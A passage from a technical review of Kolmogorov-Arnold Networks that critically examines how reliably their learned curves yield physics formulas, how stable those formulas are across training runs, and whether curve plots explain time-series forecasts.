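0.07E² + 0.93αE + 0.03E + 0.16α² + 0.04α + 2λ − 2.41 = 0

The KAN's formula contains the right terms and four small extra ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice might cross out small terms and round the coefficients to whole numbers. At E = 2 and α = 0.7, the true boundary is at λ = 0.30 and the KAN's is at 0.34. But deleting only the four extra terms moves the KAN's boundary to 0.55, because together they add 0.43, which almost cancels the error in the constant. Alice would also have to correct the constant, by rounding it to −2 or by retraining.

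Physics gives better reasons for removing most of these terms than the size of their coefficients. Reversing the signs of both α and E inverts the chain's energy levels but leaves the states as spread out as before, so the boundary must stay the same. This rules out the terms 0.03E and 0.04α. When α is 0, the model reduces to the original Aubry-André model, in which every state becomes localized at λ = 1 regardless of its energy. This rules out the E² term and fixes the constant at −2.

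Only the 0.16α² term remains, and neither argument excludes it. It may come from the squares that a KAN uses to multiply α by E, if the other curves did not fully cancel them. Alice could test this by removing the term, retraining, and checking whether accuracy falls.

### Different formulas for the same boundary

In the modified Aubry-André model, electrons can also jump to distant sites. The parameter p controls how quickly the strength of these jumps falls with distance. The exact boundary is

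E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0, with cosh p = (eᵖ + e⁻ᵖ)/2

A [4,2,1,1] KAN reaches only about 75% accuracy, so Alice switches to a [4,3,1,1] network. She then tries several ways to turn it into a formula.

| Version | What Alice decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact theory | – | 98.6% |
| Trained [4,3,1,1] network | size of the network | 98.4% |
| Automatic formula | a large library of functions | 97.1% |
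| Step 2 | prune to [4,2,1,1], then fit automatically | 97.7% |
| Step 3 | lines and parabolas, except for p | 97.7% |
| Step 4A | cosh for the curves of p | 96.6% |
| Step 4B | parabolas for the curves of p | 95.4% |

The automatic formula combines sines, arctangents, a tanh and an exponential, some of them nested. Step 4B uses only linear and squared terms. The formula printed for step 3 still contains a sine and an arctangent of λ, although Liu and colleagues describe these curves as lines or parabolas. None of the formulas resembles the exact equation, but all classify at least 95% of states correctly.

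In step 4A, Liu and colleagues imagine that Alice has guessed the cosh. This is the right function, but the fitted formula contains cosh(0.11p + 0.4) and the square of cosh(0.53p + 0.16), not cosh p. Over a moderate range of p, the first is a gentle curve that a parabola could replace. The formula has no eᵖ. It is also less accurate than the versions with sines and arctangents, so a user who chose by accuracy alone would reject the formula with the correct function.

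The five formulas agree more closely than they appear to. At E = 0 and p = 1, they all put the boundary at a λ between about 0.2 and 0.4, while the exact equation puts it at 1.76. That difference is inconsistent with accuracies above 95%, so the network's inputs were probably on a different scale from the variables in the theory. Comparing the coefficients with the exact law would require knowing that scale.

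Accuracy depends only on the sign of g, so it cannot identify the law here. Even the exact boundary can be written as many different equations. For example, dividing by cosh p gives (E + eᵖ)/cosh p − λ = 0, which classifies every state in the same way. Approximate formulas can vary even more, since they can place the boundary differently wherever the data contain few states close to it. Testing on states near the boundary, or on values of p outside the training range, would be a harder test.

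Liu and colleagues see the user's involvement as an advantage. They argue that a program that searches directly for formulas may find the exact one but usually returns nothing useful, whereas Alice can look at a KAN's curves, form a hypothesis and test it. The mosaic example supports this. But Alice is imaginary and the researchers knew the answers, so the study can't show how often a physicist would guess correctly about an unsolved model.

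### Tools for building in knowledge

In *KAN 2.0* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers turned this kind of collaboration into a set of software tools. They also introduced a node that multiplies its inputs instead of adding them. A network trained on xy then needs only one multiplication node and straight-line functions, which is much easier to recognise than a product built from squares. Such a node could produce the αE term in the generalized Aubry-André model without leaving residual α² and E² terms.

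A second tool, a compiler, converts a known formula into a KAN. It breaks the formula into a tree of operations, arranges them in layers and adds curves that pass values on unchanged where a branch is too short. It converted all 120 equations in a standard physics collection. The user can then add nodes and train the network on data, so that it keeps what the formula gets right and learns corrections.

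*KAN 2.0* also stops using a curve's magnitude to measure its importance, because magnitude ignores what later layers do with the curve's output. The new score is set to 1 at the network's output and calculated backwards from there. Each curve's score is the score of the node it feeds into, multiplied by the variation in the curve's output and divided by the variation in the node's value. For (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², the old measure ranked x₃ and x₄ above x₁ and x₂, while the new one correctly ranked all four equally.

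The last major tool searches for modules, which are groups of variables that the function combines before using the others. If f is a sum g(x) + h(y), changing y does not affect how steeply f rises with x, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is zero everywhere. For a product, the same test works on log |f|. A more general test checks whether two variables affect f only through a single combination of them, as x and y do in a function of x² + y². Applying the tests repeatedly gives a tree of larger and larger groups. The method needs only the function's derivatives, so it also works on MLPs.

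*KAN 2.0* warns that these trees can depend on the random seed and on the threshold below which a derivative counts as zero. Derivatives are less reliable than predictions because training only fits the function's values. Adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its second derivative by up to 1,000. The tree can also change during training. For sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), networks at first appeared to have learned a product of three separate functions, and the correct grouping of x₂ with x₃ appeared only later.

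### When prior knowledge helps and when it misleads

The researchers tested the tools on several physics problems with known answers. In one, they looked for conserved quantities of a weight on springs that can swing in two directions. Conserved quantities stay constant as a system moves, so they trained the network to keep its output unchanged along the direction of motion. Three random seeds gave three different results, which were the energy in each direction and the angular momentum. The dependence on the seed was useful here because all three results are correct.

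In a problem about black holes, the task was to find a change of time coordinate that reveals a hidden symmetry. The solution is a single curve that can have either sign, but the KAN usually learned one sign on the left and the other on the right, with an unwanted break in between. Only about one seed in three gave a smooth curve. An MLP found the smooth solution, and a KAN that started from that solution and used a grid of 1,000 intervals then reduced the error from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵.

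Another experiment concerned the Lagrangian, a function from which physicists derive a system's equations of motion. For a pendulum, the KAN recovered the expected parabola and cosine. For a particle moving near the speed of light, the researchers assumed that the first step in the velocity term was a square, and the software suggested functions for the second. The square root x^(1/2) fitted slightly better than x^(−1/2), but the researchers chose x^(−1/2) because kinetic energy should grow without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

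That argument is weaker than it seems because a Lagrangian is not an energy. The textbook Lagrangian of a relativistic particle contains −√(1 − v²), where v is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and this has the form the researchers rejected. The right function for their simulated data depends on the formula that generated the data. The two fits were too close for the researchers to choose between them on that basis, so they relied on an assumption about physics that others might not share.

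The clearest case of misleading knowledge comes from the study of a rubber-like material. The network had to predict stress from nine numbers, F₁₁ to F₃₃, that describe how the material is deformed. Engineers use a simple linear law for small deformations, and the researchers compiled it into a KAN as a starting point. For one component of the stress, the results were:

- True law: 0.42(F₁₁F₂₁ + F₁₂F₂₂ + F₁₃F₂₃)
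- Starting from the linear law: 0.42(F₁₂ + F₂₁) + 0.44F₁₃F₂₃ − 0.03F₂₁² + 0.02F₁₂²
- Starting from random curves: 0.42(F₁₁F₂₁ + F₁₂F₂₂ + F₁₃F₂₃)

The last two had errors of 7 × 10⁻³ and 6 × 10⁻⁹. The linear law is a good approximation, and training never moved far from it. For another component, starting from the linear law worked only after the researchers added the determinant of the nine numbers as an extra input, assuming it mattered. They write that prior knowledge skews such rediscoveries and that the software's main benefit is making guesses easy to test. They also note that KANs become harder to interpret as they grow, even if each curve remains readable.

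### Later applications

More recent studies of physical systems have mostly recovered known laws too, and some of their checks are weaker than they look. The particle-mass study by He and colleagues also covered a second family, whose members have four distinct masses. The formula they obtained there has four adjustable coefficients:

M = −188.26Y + 39.14·I(I + 1) − 17.03Y² + 1115.50

Four coefficients can match any four masses in this family, so the close fit is no evidence for the law. The actual law has only three free coefficients, because the coefficient of Y² must be −1/4 of the coefficient of I(I + 1), which would make it −9.79 here instead of −17.03. The fit lacks this constraint, which allows the actual law to predict one mass from the other three.

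Karn and Kumar (2026), in *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics*, trained [2,5,2] KANs on six known systems in which a point z = x + iy moves through the plane with a velocity given by a formula such as z² + c or eᶻ + c. For all six, the library functions that best fit the dominant learned curves belonged to the correct family, such as polynomial or exponential. However, the library contained only eight functions, chosen to include these families, and the researchers used a single random seed. An ordinary MLP with 16 times as many parameters predicted the velocities more accurately.

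Naming a function family also gives much less information than recovering an equation. The two components of eᶻ are eˣ cos y and eˣ sin y, so a complete formula needs an exponential, a sine, a cosine and two products. The formula for sin z needs cosh y and sinh y, which the library did not contain. Karn and Kumar compared the learned motion with the true equations, and the velocity fields agreed well, but this tests the whole network, not the names given to its curves.

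In *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension*, Dai, Yi and colleagues (2026) returned to localization, this time with particles that repel each other. Physicists disagree about how much disorder, W, it takes to localize such a system. Computers can only handle short chains exactly, and different ways of extrapolating to longer ones give different results. One puts the transition near W = 3.7, while another gives an estimate that keeps rising with the length of the chain.

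The researchers simulated a chain of 16 sites with eight particles. They described each state by four numbers already used to detect localization, including the logarithm of the sum in the fractal dimension above. They took 20,000 states, half from very weak disorder (W = 0.2) and half from very strong disorder (W = 12). They trained a [4,5,1] KAN on 10,000 of these states and tested it on the rest, then applied it to the disorder strengths in between. This produced a map of localized and extended states at each energy, rather than a formula, with a transition around W = 2.8. Earlier machine-learning studies had reported a similar value.

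The KAN classified more than 99.9% of test states correctly, but these came from the same two extremes as the training states, where classification is easy. This accuracy therefore does not establish that the network puts the boundary in the right place. To check the boundary, Dai and colleagues compared the KAN's map with one based on a standard measure of localization and one from a larger neural network that used all 12,870 probabilities describing each state. The maps were very similar. This is useful evidence that the four numbers contain most of the relevant information, but the larger network was trained on the same two extremes, so both networks could make the same error.

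KANs trained on only one of the four numbers gave different values for the critical disorder, higher for two of the numbers and lower for the other two. Dai and colleagues conclude that the numbers capture different aspects of the transition and that combining them gives a more balanced result. But the two extremes contain no information about how to weigh the four numbers when they conflict, so the combined boundary depends partly on how the network happens to interpolate between them. The 25 learned curves could show how it interpolates. Dai and colleagues plot one curve in detail to explain how a spline works, and they rank the inputs using importance scores, but they do not use the shapes of the curves to explain where the boundary falls.

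## Repeated training: whether the same formula comes back

A formula read from a trained network is weak evidence about the data if a second training run would produce a different one. The formulas for the phase boundaries differed mainly because the imaginary user made different choices. But a new random seed can also change the learned curves, even with the same data and settings. Some of these differences disappear when the curves are combined into a formula, but others lead to formulas whose predictions differ outside the training data.

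### Shifts, scales and signs

Consider a hidden node that adds two curves, h = φ₁(x) + φ₂(y), and passes the sum to an outer curve Φ. As in an additive model, a constant can move from φ₁ to φ₂ without changing h or any prediction. One can also multiply both inner curves by any number a except zero and add constants b₁ and b₂ to them. The hidden value is then u = ah + b₁ + b₂, and a new outer curve undoes the change:

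Φ_new(u) = Φ((u − b₁ − b₂) / a)

If a is negative, the inner curves flip upside down. In Alice's formula, exp(sin(πx) + y²), choosing a = −1 gives the inner curves −sin(πx) and −y² and the outer curve exp(−u). At x = 0.5 and y = 1, the hidden value is −2 and the output is still e². A reader who looked only at the plot for y would think large values of y lower the output.

In a [2,5,1] network, these freedoms amount to 19 numbers that can change without affecting the final formula. Each of the five hidden nodes has three (a, b₁ and b₂), and the five output curves can exchange constants as long as their total stays the same, which adds four more. Even after someone fixes all the shifts and sizes, the hidden nodes can appear in 120 orders and each can have either sign, so 3,840 different-looking diagrams describe the same network and give the same formula.

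*On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* proves that there are no other freedoms when the network has a single hidden node, at least two of its incoming curves aren't constant, and its outer curve always rises or always falls. Centring each inner curve at zero and fixing their combined size then leaves only the choice of sign. The proof depends on the node only being able to add. Suppose another network with the same output used a bent version of the hidden value, k(h). For any two contributions s and t, k(s + t) would have to be a function of s plus a function of t. This requires k(s + t) + k(0) = k(s) + k(t), and the only continuous functions with this property are straight lines.

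With a single input, there are no terms to add together, so the argument fails. A network can compute x⁶ on the range from 0 to 1 by squaring and then cubing, or by cubing and then squaring, and infinitely many other pairs of curves also work. The theorem doesn't cover networks with several hidden nodes either. If two nodes have outgoing curves that are straight lines of slope 1, any function of x can be subtracted from one node and added to the other without changing the output, much as effects can shift between correlated inputs in an additive model.

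In *Forecasting VIX using interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025), the shapes were stable but this freedom remained. The VIX is an index of how much investors expect US share prices to fluctuate. The researchers used KANs with two hidden nodes, then tried ten nodes, and three layers with four nodes in each hidden layer. On all three of their datasets, most of the learned curves remained straight lines, which is good evidence that the relationship is roughly linear. The slope of any one line means much less, since a total slope of 2 can come from two paths with slopes of 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. Only the total for each input is comparable between runs.

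Curves can also vary where they have little data. Some intervals of the outer curve's grid often contain almost no hidden values, so the spline can take extreme values there without raising the training error. In the simulations of *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, coefficients would have reached 7,680 without a limit. The researchers capped them at values below 10, and the cap took effect in 676 of 1,120 fits of outer curves.

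### Different networks for the same function

Two networks can also compute the same function by different methods. For example, a [2,2,1] network can multiply with either of the two identities mentioned earlier:

- xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2
- xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Only the first network has parabolas on the edges leaving the inputs, and shifting or rescaling a hidden value can't turn a parabola into a line. Both networks are exact, so more data or more accurate training can't show which one is right.

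The second identity belongs to a whole family, because for any c other than zero

xy = ((x + cy)² − (x − cy)²) / (4c)

With c = 10, x = 2 and y = 3, this gives (32² − 28²)/40 = 6. The lines for y are now ten times as steep as the lines for x, although x and y play the same role in the product. Someone who judged the inputs by the heights of their curves would wrongly conclude that y matters more. The penalties on curve size during training favour some members of the family over others for reasons unrelated to the data.

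If x and y are positive, one hidden node is enough, since xy = exp(log x + log y). In the original KAN study, a network learned division as exp(log x − log y). The multiplication nodes of *KAN 2.0* add another way to represent a product.

Sometimes an unexpected network suggests a better way to understand a formula. In relativity, two velocities u and v in the same direction, measured as fractions of the speed of light, combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv). The researchers who introduced KANs built a five-layer network for this formula by hand, using separate steps for multiplication and division. Pruning found a network with only two layers. They explained this with the identity

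(u + v) / (1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For u = v = 0.5, the left side is 1/1.25 = 0.8. On the right, artanh 0.5 is about 0.549, and tanh(1.099) is also 0.8. Their paper prints arctan instead of artanh, which would give 0.73. Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and the identity means that rapidities simply add. The researchers suggest that someone who didn't know about rapidity could discover it from the KAN. However, the pruned network had shape [2,2,1], while the identity needs only [2,1,1]. The second hidden node may have been redundant, or the network may have used another method.

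The same study reports results for 27 physics formulas. For 15 of them, the smallest network with a typical error below 0.01 had a different shape from the most accurate one. For a simple ratio a/b, the two shapes were [2,1,1] and [2,2,1,1,1]. The researchers tried three random seeds for each setting but reported only the best results, so the study doesn't show how often different seeds produced the same shape.

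### Different names for the same curve

Symbolic fitting adds another source of variation, because a curve over a short range may match several functions. Between −0.5 and 0.5, sin x and x − x³/6 differ by less than 0.0003. If the trained curve is off by 0.001, the wrong function may fit it better. At x = 3, however, the sine is 0.14 and the polynomial is −1.5.

The shifts and scales that symbolic fitting allows make this worse. Three functions from a typical library show the problem:

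| x | tanh x | arctan x | sin(√2·x)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.464 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 1.249 | −0.631 |

Between −0.5 and 0.5, each candidate function fits the others with an R² above 0.9999, so a tiny change in the learned curve can decide which one the software selects. Their predictions differ greatly at x = 3. Training on a wider range of inputs would distinguish them, if such data exist.

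Two training runs may have found the same formula even if one uses cosines where the other uses sines, because a cosine is a shifted sine. A fair comparison has to count equivalent formulas as the same, but it also has to distinguish functions that agree only on the training range.

### Choosing functions by the whole network's error

Sovrano and colleagues tested how much routine choices affect the conversion from curves to formulas. They used ten formulas from a benchmark based on Richard Feynman's physics lectures, with up to 2,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples for each. Their networks had one hidden layer with addition nodes and two multiplication nodes. Their library contained 25 functions, including powers, roots, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses.

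The standard method fits each curve separately and keeps the function with the smallest error. The software can also favour simpler functions, but Sovrano and colleagues switched this off because the simplicity scores are arbitrary and can lead the software to pick a wrong function when two fit almost equally well. Their results may therefore differ from those of a user with other settings.

Their alternative chooses each function by its effect on the whole network:

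1. Select the most important curve that is still a spline.
2. Save the network and replace this curve with one of the candidate functions.
3. Train the whole network briefly and measure its error on held-back data.
4. Restore the saved network and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other candidates.
5. Permanently insert the function that gave the lowest error, then return to step 1.

This method catches functions that match a curve well but cause errors later in the network, but it is slow. With 25 candidates per curve and 100 training steps per candidate, a network with 20 curves needs 50,000 steps, whereas each stage of the ordinary training took 200. The method also never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss functions that work well only in combination.

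A third method tries to save time by making the choice during training. Each edge starts as a weighted mixture of all the library functions:

φ(x) = Σₖ πₖ · (αₖ gₖ(βₖx + γₖ) + δₖ)

The weights πₖ, called gates, are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts them together with the shifts and scales, and a penalty pushes the weight on each edge toward a single function. The software gradually removes the functions with the smallest weights until five remain. At the end it keeps the one with the largest weight and checks that choice against the other four with a short version of the whole-network search.

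Sovrano and colleagues also repeated the first two methods on networks whose curves are sums of bell-shaped bumps (radial basis functions) instead of splines, for a total of five methods. Their reference setting had 5 addition nodes, a penalty strength of 0.01 and three cycles of pruning and retraining. They varied one of these at a time, testing up to 100 addition nodes, penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1, and 1 to 5 cycles. They also tried three random seeds at the reference setting. The table gives the median squared error on test data across the changes in node count, penalty and number of cycles.

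| Formula | Separate fitting, splines | Best method | Its median error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 9.49 | whole-network, radial | 0.0212 | 99.8% |
| Gravitational force | 0.0992 | whole-network, splines | 0.000248 | 99.8% |
| Kinetic energy | 69.4 | whole-network, splines | 0.643 | 99.1% |
| Relativistic mass | 0.0736 | whole-network, radial | 0.00134 | 98.2% |
| Potential of a moving charge | 0.00113 | whole-network, splines | 0.0000325 | 97.1% |
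| Doppler effect | 0.0188 | whole-network, radial | 0.00209 | 88.9% |
| Magnetic moment | 0.000217 | separate, radial | 0.0000305 | 85.9% |
| Dipole field, in angles | 0.000222 | separate, radial | 0.000067 | 69.8% |
| Field of a point charge | 0.000381 | whole-network, splines | 0.000141 | 63.0% |
| Dipole field, in coordinates | 0.00258 | separate, radial | 0.00223 | 13.6% |

The errors depend on each formula's units, so they are comparable only within a row. The friction formula is the product of two numbers, which the network's multiplication nodes could compute using straight lines as the learned functions. Separate fitting still did badly on this formula, so its failures are not limited to complicated formulas.

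Whole-network selection was best on seven of the ten formulas, and on six of these it was statistically significantly better than separate fitting with splines. Separate fitting with radial curves was best on the other three. For the magnetic moment and the dipole field in angles, separate fitting with radial curves was significantly better than whole-network selection with radial curves. How the network represents its curves can therefore matter as much as how the software names them. The significance tests slightly overstate the evidence because they count the reference run three times, once in each sweep.

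The medians also hide occasional failures. On the dipole field in coordinates, separate fitting of radial curves had the lowest median error, 0.00223. But at the reference setting, its error over three seeds averaged 4.51 with a standard deviation of 7.81. That is possible only if one error was about 13.5 and the other two were close to zero, so one of the three seeds must have failed badly. For kinetic energy, the error over three seeds averaged about 1,310 for separate fitting with splines, compared with 0.74 for whole-network selection. Each seed also changed the training samples, so this variation doesn't come from the random starting values alone.

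The gated method was the least dependable. It had no successful runs at the reference setting for gravitational force or kinetic energy, and only one seed worked for each of two other formulas. Across the sweeps, it produced usable results for only six of the ten formulas, beating separate fitting with splines on three and losing on three. Sovrano and colleagues think that the schedule removed functions before the gates had settled, and that longer training before pruning might help.

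All these numbers measure prediction error, which is only partial evidence of whether the same formula comes back. A run with an error near zero and one with an error of 13.5 have clearly found different formulas, but two runs with equally small errors may have too, such as one with a tanh and one with an arctan. Sovrano and colleagues judged the consistency of the formulas by inspection and concluded that it improved. They left a numerical measure, such as the overlap between the functions in two formulas, to future work. They also noted that the methods used different amounts of computation, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

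### Building the choice into the network

Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, make the choice of function a central part of the architecture. Each unit first forms a weighted sum s of all the values from the previous layer, as an MLP does, and then applies a single library function f:

output = A · f(γs + β) + B

This uses fewer functions than a standard KAN, but they are harder to relate to the inputs. In a layer that receives six values, the horizontal axis of a unit's curve is a mixture of all six.

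During training, each unit has several candidate sums, usually three, each with its own weighted mixture of library functions. The weights are spread out at first so that many functions can be tried. A temperature setting then falls gradually, which concentrates each mixture on one function. A step called hardening keeps the function with the largest weight for each candidate and selects the candidate whose mixture was most concentrated. An optional set of gates can remove whole units. Training then continues with the chosen functions fixed, so that the remaining parameters can adjust to them.

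On 250 samples of x² between 0 and 5, the network kept one unit in each of its two layers, a straight line followed by a square. Its relative error was about 0.001%, and its predictions remained accurate beyond the training range. The second test was harder:

F(x) = sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x)

The network used a square, three sines, a cosine and the function 1/(1 + x²), with an error of 0.8%. These include all the main functions in the target formula, but the list alone is not enough to recover it, because the network combines them differently. The formula multiplies a sine by 1/(1 + x²), whereas the network adds a cosine and a 1/(1 + x²) whose arguments contain sines of other sines.

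Another experiment shows directly how the choice can change. The researchers trained the network to solve an equation from chemistry that describes how a substance spreads and reacts. The solution was sin³(6x), and the network also had to estimate a reaction coefficient, whose true value was 0.7. They ran the experiment once for x between −2 and 2 and once for x between −4 and 4, both times with 24 units in four layers.

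| Range of x | Sines and cosines | Straight lines | Squares | Exponentials | Error | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 13 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0.06% | 0.6994 |
| −4 to 4 | 21 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.94% | 0.6985 |

Faroughi and colleagues interpret the growing share of sines and cosines as progress towards the correct form. That is plausible, since a wider range contains more waves and makes polynomials and exponentials less useful. But the solution is the same on both ranges, so the choice of functions depends on how much of the solution the data cover. Neither network found a compact formula, although two sine units in one layer would have been enough, since sin³(6x) = (3 sin(6x) − sin(18x))/4.

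Symbolic-KAN was more accurate than the other networks. On the wider range, a KAN built from polynomials had an error of 21% and an MLP 22%. On another equation, with the solution sin(πx) sinh(πy), Symbolic-KAN had an error of 0.11% and the MLP 0.27%. Symbolic-KAN chose mostly sin, cos, sinh and cosh. The researchers had included all four in a library of only eight functions, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the network can find the right family.

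Faroughi and colleagues also fitted the motion of an oscillator with weak damping. They supplied the form of its equations and left three coefficients unknown. With data for 20 units of time, all three estimates were within about 1% of the true values, but with data for 50 units, the estimate of the damping coefficient was 7% too low. The estimates remained fairly accurate when the researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the network. This is evidence that the estimates are stable, but the functions inside the network changed between the two time ranges. The researchers did not report whether different random seeds led to the same functions.

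### Evidence from repeated runs

Researchers disagree about whether KAN curves are reproducible. *The Wrath of KAN* (2025) reports that the learned curves can change between training runs, though it doesn't measure by how much. Its KAN predicts a radio signal from hydrogen in the early universe, and the paper warns that this randomness may prevent anyone from linking the curves to physical equations. *TabKAN* (2025), a study of KANs for tabular data, argues that their explicit functions make interpretations reproducible, unlike explanation tools whose results vary with how they sample the data. This is true for a single trained network, since plotting it again gives the same curves, but retraining it may produce different ones.

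The largest set of repeated runs comes from *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), which trained the same KAN with 468 random seeds. Some seeds produced very large validation errors, while an MLP trained with several hundred seeds was much more consistent. Someone who trains a KAN only once therefore risks getting a poor one, but can detect this from the validation error. The study did not compare the curves from the successful runs.

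Recovering a known formula is a stricter test than prediction error. Adding irrelevant inputs to clean data lowered the recovery rates of Bühler and Guillén-Gosálbez's KAN-based method by only 2 to 7 percentage points, to 86.7% for easy equations, 55% for medium ones and 10% for hard ones. The rate for PySR, a program that searches directly for formulas, fell from 60% to 20% on the easy equations. These rates are shares of equations recovered, so they don't show how often the KAN-based method would find the same equation again with a different seed.

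*Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) estimates the probability that a training run ends with the right formula, for networks that learn a formula as a tree of operations with gates similar to those above. Each estimate uses up to 256 runs, from 64 seeds and four ways of setting the starting values. A run counts as a success only if the formula has the correct structure and every learned constant is within 0.000001 of its target. The comparison treats a + b and b + a as the same. If the probability of success were 80%, two independent runs would both find the right formula 64% of the time.

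None of these studies measures how often separately trained KANs agree on their curves or formulas. The closest result is from Phan and colleagues, who found that a related model trained on the knot data ranked the same input first in all ten runs, but a ranking contains much less information than a curve. A comparison of curves would treat the two networks for xy as different, even after allowing for differences in order, shift, scale and sign. One could compare formulas by simplifying them algebraically and checking their predictions outside the training range, where a tanh and an arctan no longer agree.

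## Forecasting: whether the model uses the curves it shows

A curve that reappears in every training run may still have little effect on a model's predictions. A reader can check this with algebra in a network with three curves, but forecasting networks have tens of thousands. In *Temporal Functional Circuits*, Mysore (2026) therefore removed curves from trained networks and measured how much worse the forecasts became.

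### Curves over hidden values

*DecompKAN* (Mysore, 2026), an earlier model by the same researcher, shows what is missing from a plot of its curves. It predicts the next 96 values of a weather measurement from the last 336. The model first rescales the 336 values to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then separates a slow trend from the remainder and gives each part its own KAN. Before passing a part to its KAN, the model cuts it into 41 overlapping patches of 16 time steps and turns each patch into 32 numbers, each a different learned weighted sum of the 16 values. Each KAN therefore receives 41 × 32 = 1,312 numbers, and 83,968 curves connect them to the 64 nodes of its first hidden layer.

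Each of these curves has one of the weighted sums as its horizontal axis, which has no unit. A value of 1.5 could come from a steady rise or a single spike. Because of the rescaling, the same value could also stand for different temperatures in winter and summer.

For each KAN, Mysore plotted the eight first-layer curves with the largest range. They mostly oscillated on the weather data and looked like thresholds on the body-sensor data. Mysore acknowledged that linking the curves to measurements would take further analysis, but also wrote that experts could inspect any curve for physical plausibility. It is hard to see how an expert could judge an oscillation in an unnamed weighted sum. The curves did not always improve prediction. Replacing the KAN with linear layers raised the error by 2.5% on the weather data, but lowered it by 1.4% and 2.8% on two sets of readings from power-grid transformers.

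A month later, Mysore argued that seeing a spline does not explain a forecast. A plot doesn't show which past measurements produced the hidden value, whether later layers suppress the curve's output, or whether the forecast would change without the curve. Mysore compares this to a 2018 finding by Julius Adebayo and others about heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier relies on. Some of these maps looked reasonable even when the classifier's weights were random.

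Other studies offer the plots as the explanation. *TSKAN* (2025), which models people's experience of video streaming, reports that the penalty for interruptions is directly visible in its inner and outer curves. But the output of an inner curve still passes through an outer one, which can reverse its direction. *Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) describes each curve as the complete transformation of one input, readable "without approximation or attribution". This isn't true of a KAN with a hidden layer, though it is true of an additive model. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Spatially Independent Multispectral Land Classification* (2026) explains a random forest and an MLP with SHAP, but explains the KAN with the KAN's own importance scores. Applying SHAP to the KAN too would have provided a check on those scores.

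The network can also be designed to avoid part of the problem. *Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) compresses the history of each input into a single number without mixing it with other inputs. A single KAN layer then predicts each future time step by summing one curve per input. The reader knows which input each curve belongs to, but the horizontal axis is still a computed number rather than, say, a temperature in degrees.

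### A linear forecast plus a correction

Mysore's second model keeps the patches but adds a linear forecast, which the KANs only correct:

forecast = linear part + g₁ · KAN(trend) + g₂ · KAN(remainder)

The gates g₁ and g₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that small MLPs compute from the input. A penalty during training pushes them towards 0, so the KANs contribute only where they reduce the error enough to outweigh the penalty.

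Mysore compared this model with alternatives that use the same preprocessing. One alternative, attention, weights different parts of the input. The table shows the mean squared error of 96-step forecasts on five of the eight datasets. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly readings from electrical transformers.

| Forecasting method | Weather | Solar power | Electricity use | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
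| Linear only | 0.152 | 0.204 | 0.131 | 0.453 | 0.240 |
| KAN only | 0.149 | 0.183 | 0.132 | 0.477 | 0.244 |
| Attention | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.460 | 0.251 |
| Linear + gated KAN | 0.149 | 0.182 | 0.132 | 0.451 | 0.243 |
| Linear + gated MLP | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.131 | 0.453 | 0.239 |

No method was consistently best, and many differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. The gated MLP was about as accurate as the gated KAN. Mysore concludes that the KAN's value lies in its interpretability, so the case for using it depends on whether the curves explain the forecasts.

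The gate values were a poor measure of how much the KANs contribute. On the weather data, the gates were open by less than 5% on average, yet the correction was 38% as large as the forecast. A gate of 0.05 applied to an output of 10 adds the same 0.5 as a gate of 0.5 applied to an output of 1, so training can make up for a nearly closed gate with larger curves. The correction was 71% as large as the forecast for solar power and only 0.4% for ETTh1.

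### Four parts of an explanation

Mysore explains a curve by showing the curve itself, the past time steps that drive it, its importance, and the effect of removing it.

The position of a curve's input shows roughly which time steps the curve depends on. For example, one of the weather curves takes input 1,299 of 1,312, counting from 0. Each patch supplies 32 inputs, and 1,299/32 is about 40.6, so this input comes from patch 40, the last. The curve therefore depends on the 16 most recent measurements. To find which of these matter most, Mysore calculates how strongly the curve's contribution to the forecast responds to a small change in each measurement.

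The importance of a curve φ is

I = average over examples of |φ(z) · ∂ŷ/∂a|

where z is the hidden value that enters the curve, a = φ(z) is its output, and ŷ is the forecast, added up over all future steps. The derivative measures how much the forecast changes per unit of a. If the curve's output is 0.5 and the derivative is 0.2, the product is 0.1, which is roughly how far the forecast would move if the output dropped to zero. A closed gate makes the derivative zero, so curves behind it get no importance however tall they are.

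The removal effect is

Δ = average over test examples of (error without the curve − error of the full model)

A positive Δ means the curve helps. For the reported results, Mysore removes a curve either by setting its output to zero or by deleting only its spline part, which leaves the fixed silu function and its weight. Replacing the output with its average would be a cleaner test, because zeroing also removes any constant the curve adds, and that constant is arbitrary.

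### What happened when curves were removed

For the main test, Mysore ranked the first-layer curves of the remainder KAN by range, the difference between a curve's highest and lowest values on the spline's grid. The table shows the increase in mean squared error, in units of 10⁻⁴, after zeroing the curves with the largest range, randomly chosen curves, or those with the smallest range. ETTm2 is another set of transformer readings.

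| Dataset | Curves removed | Largest range | Random | Smallest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
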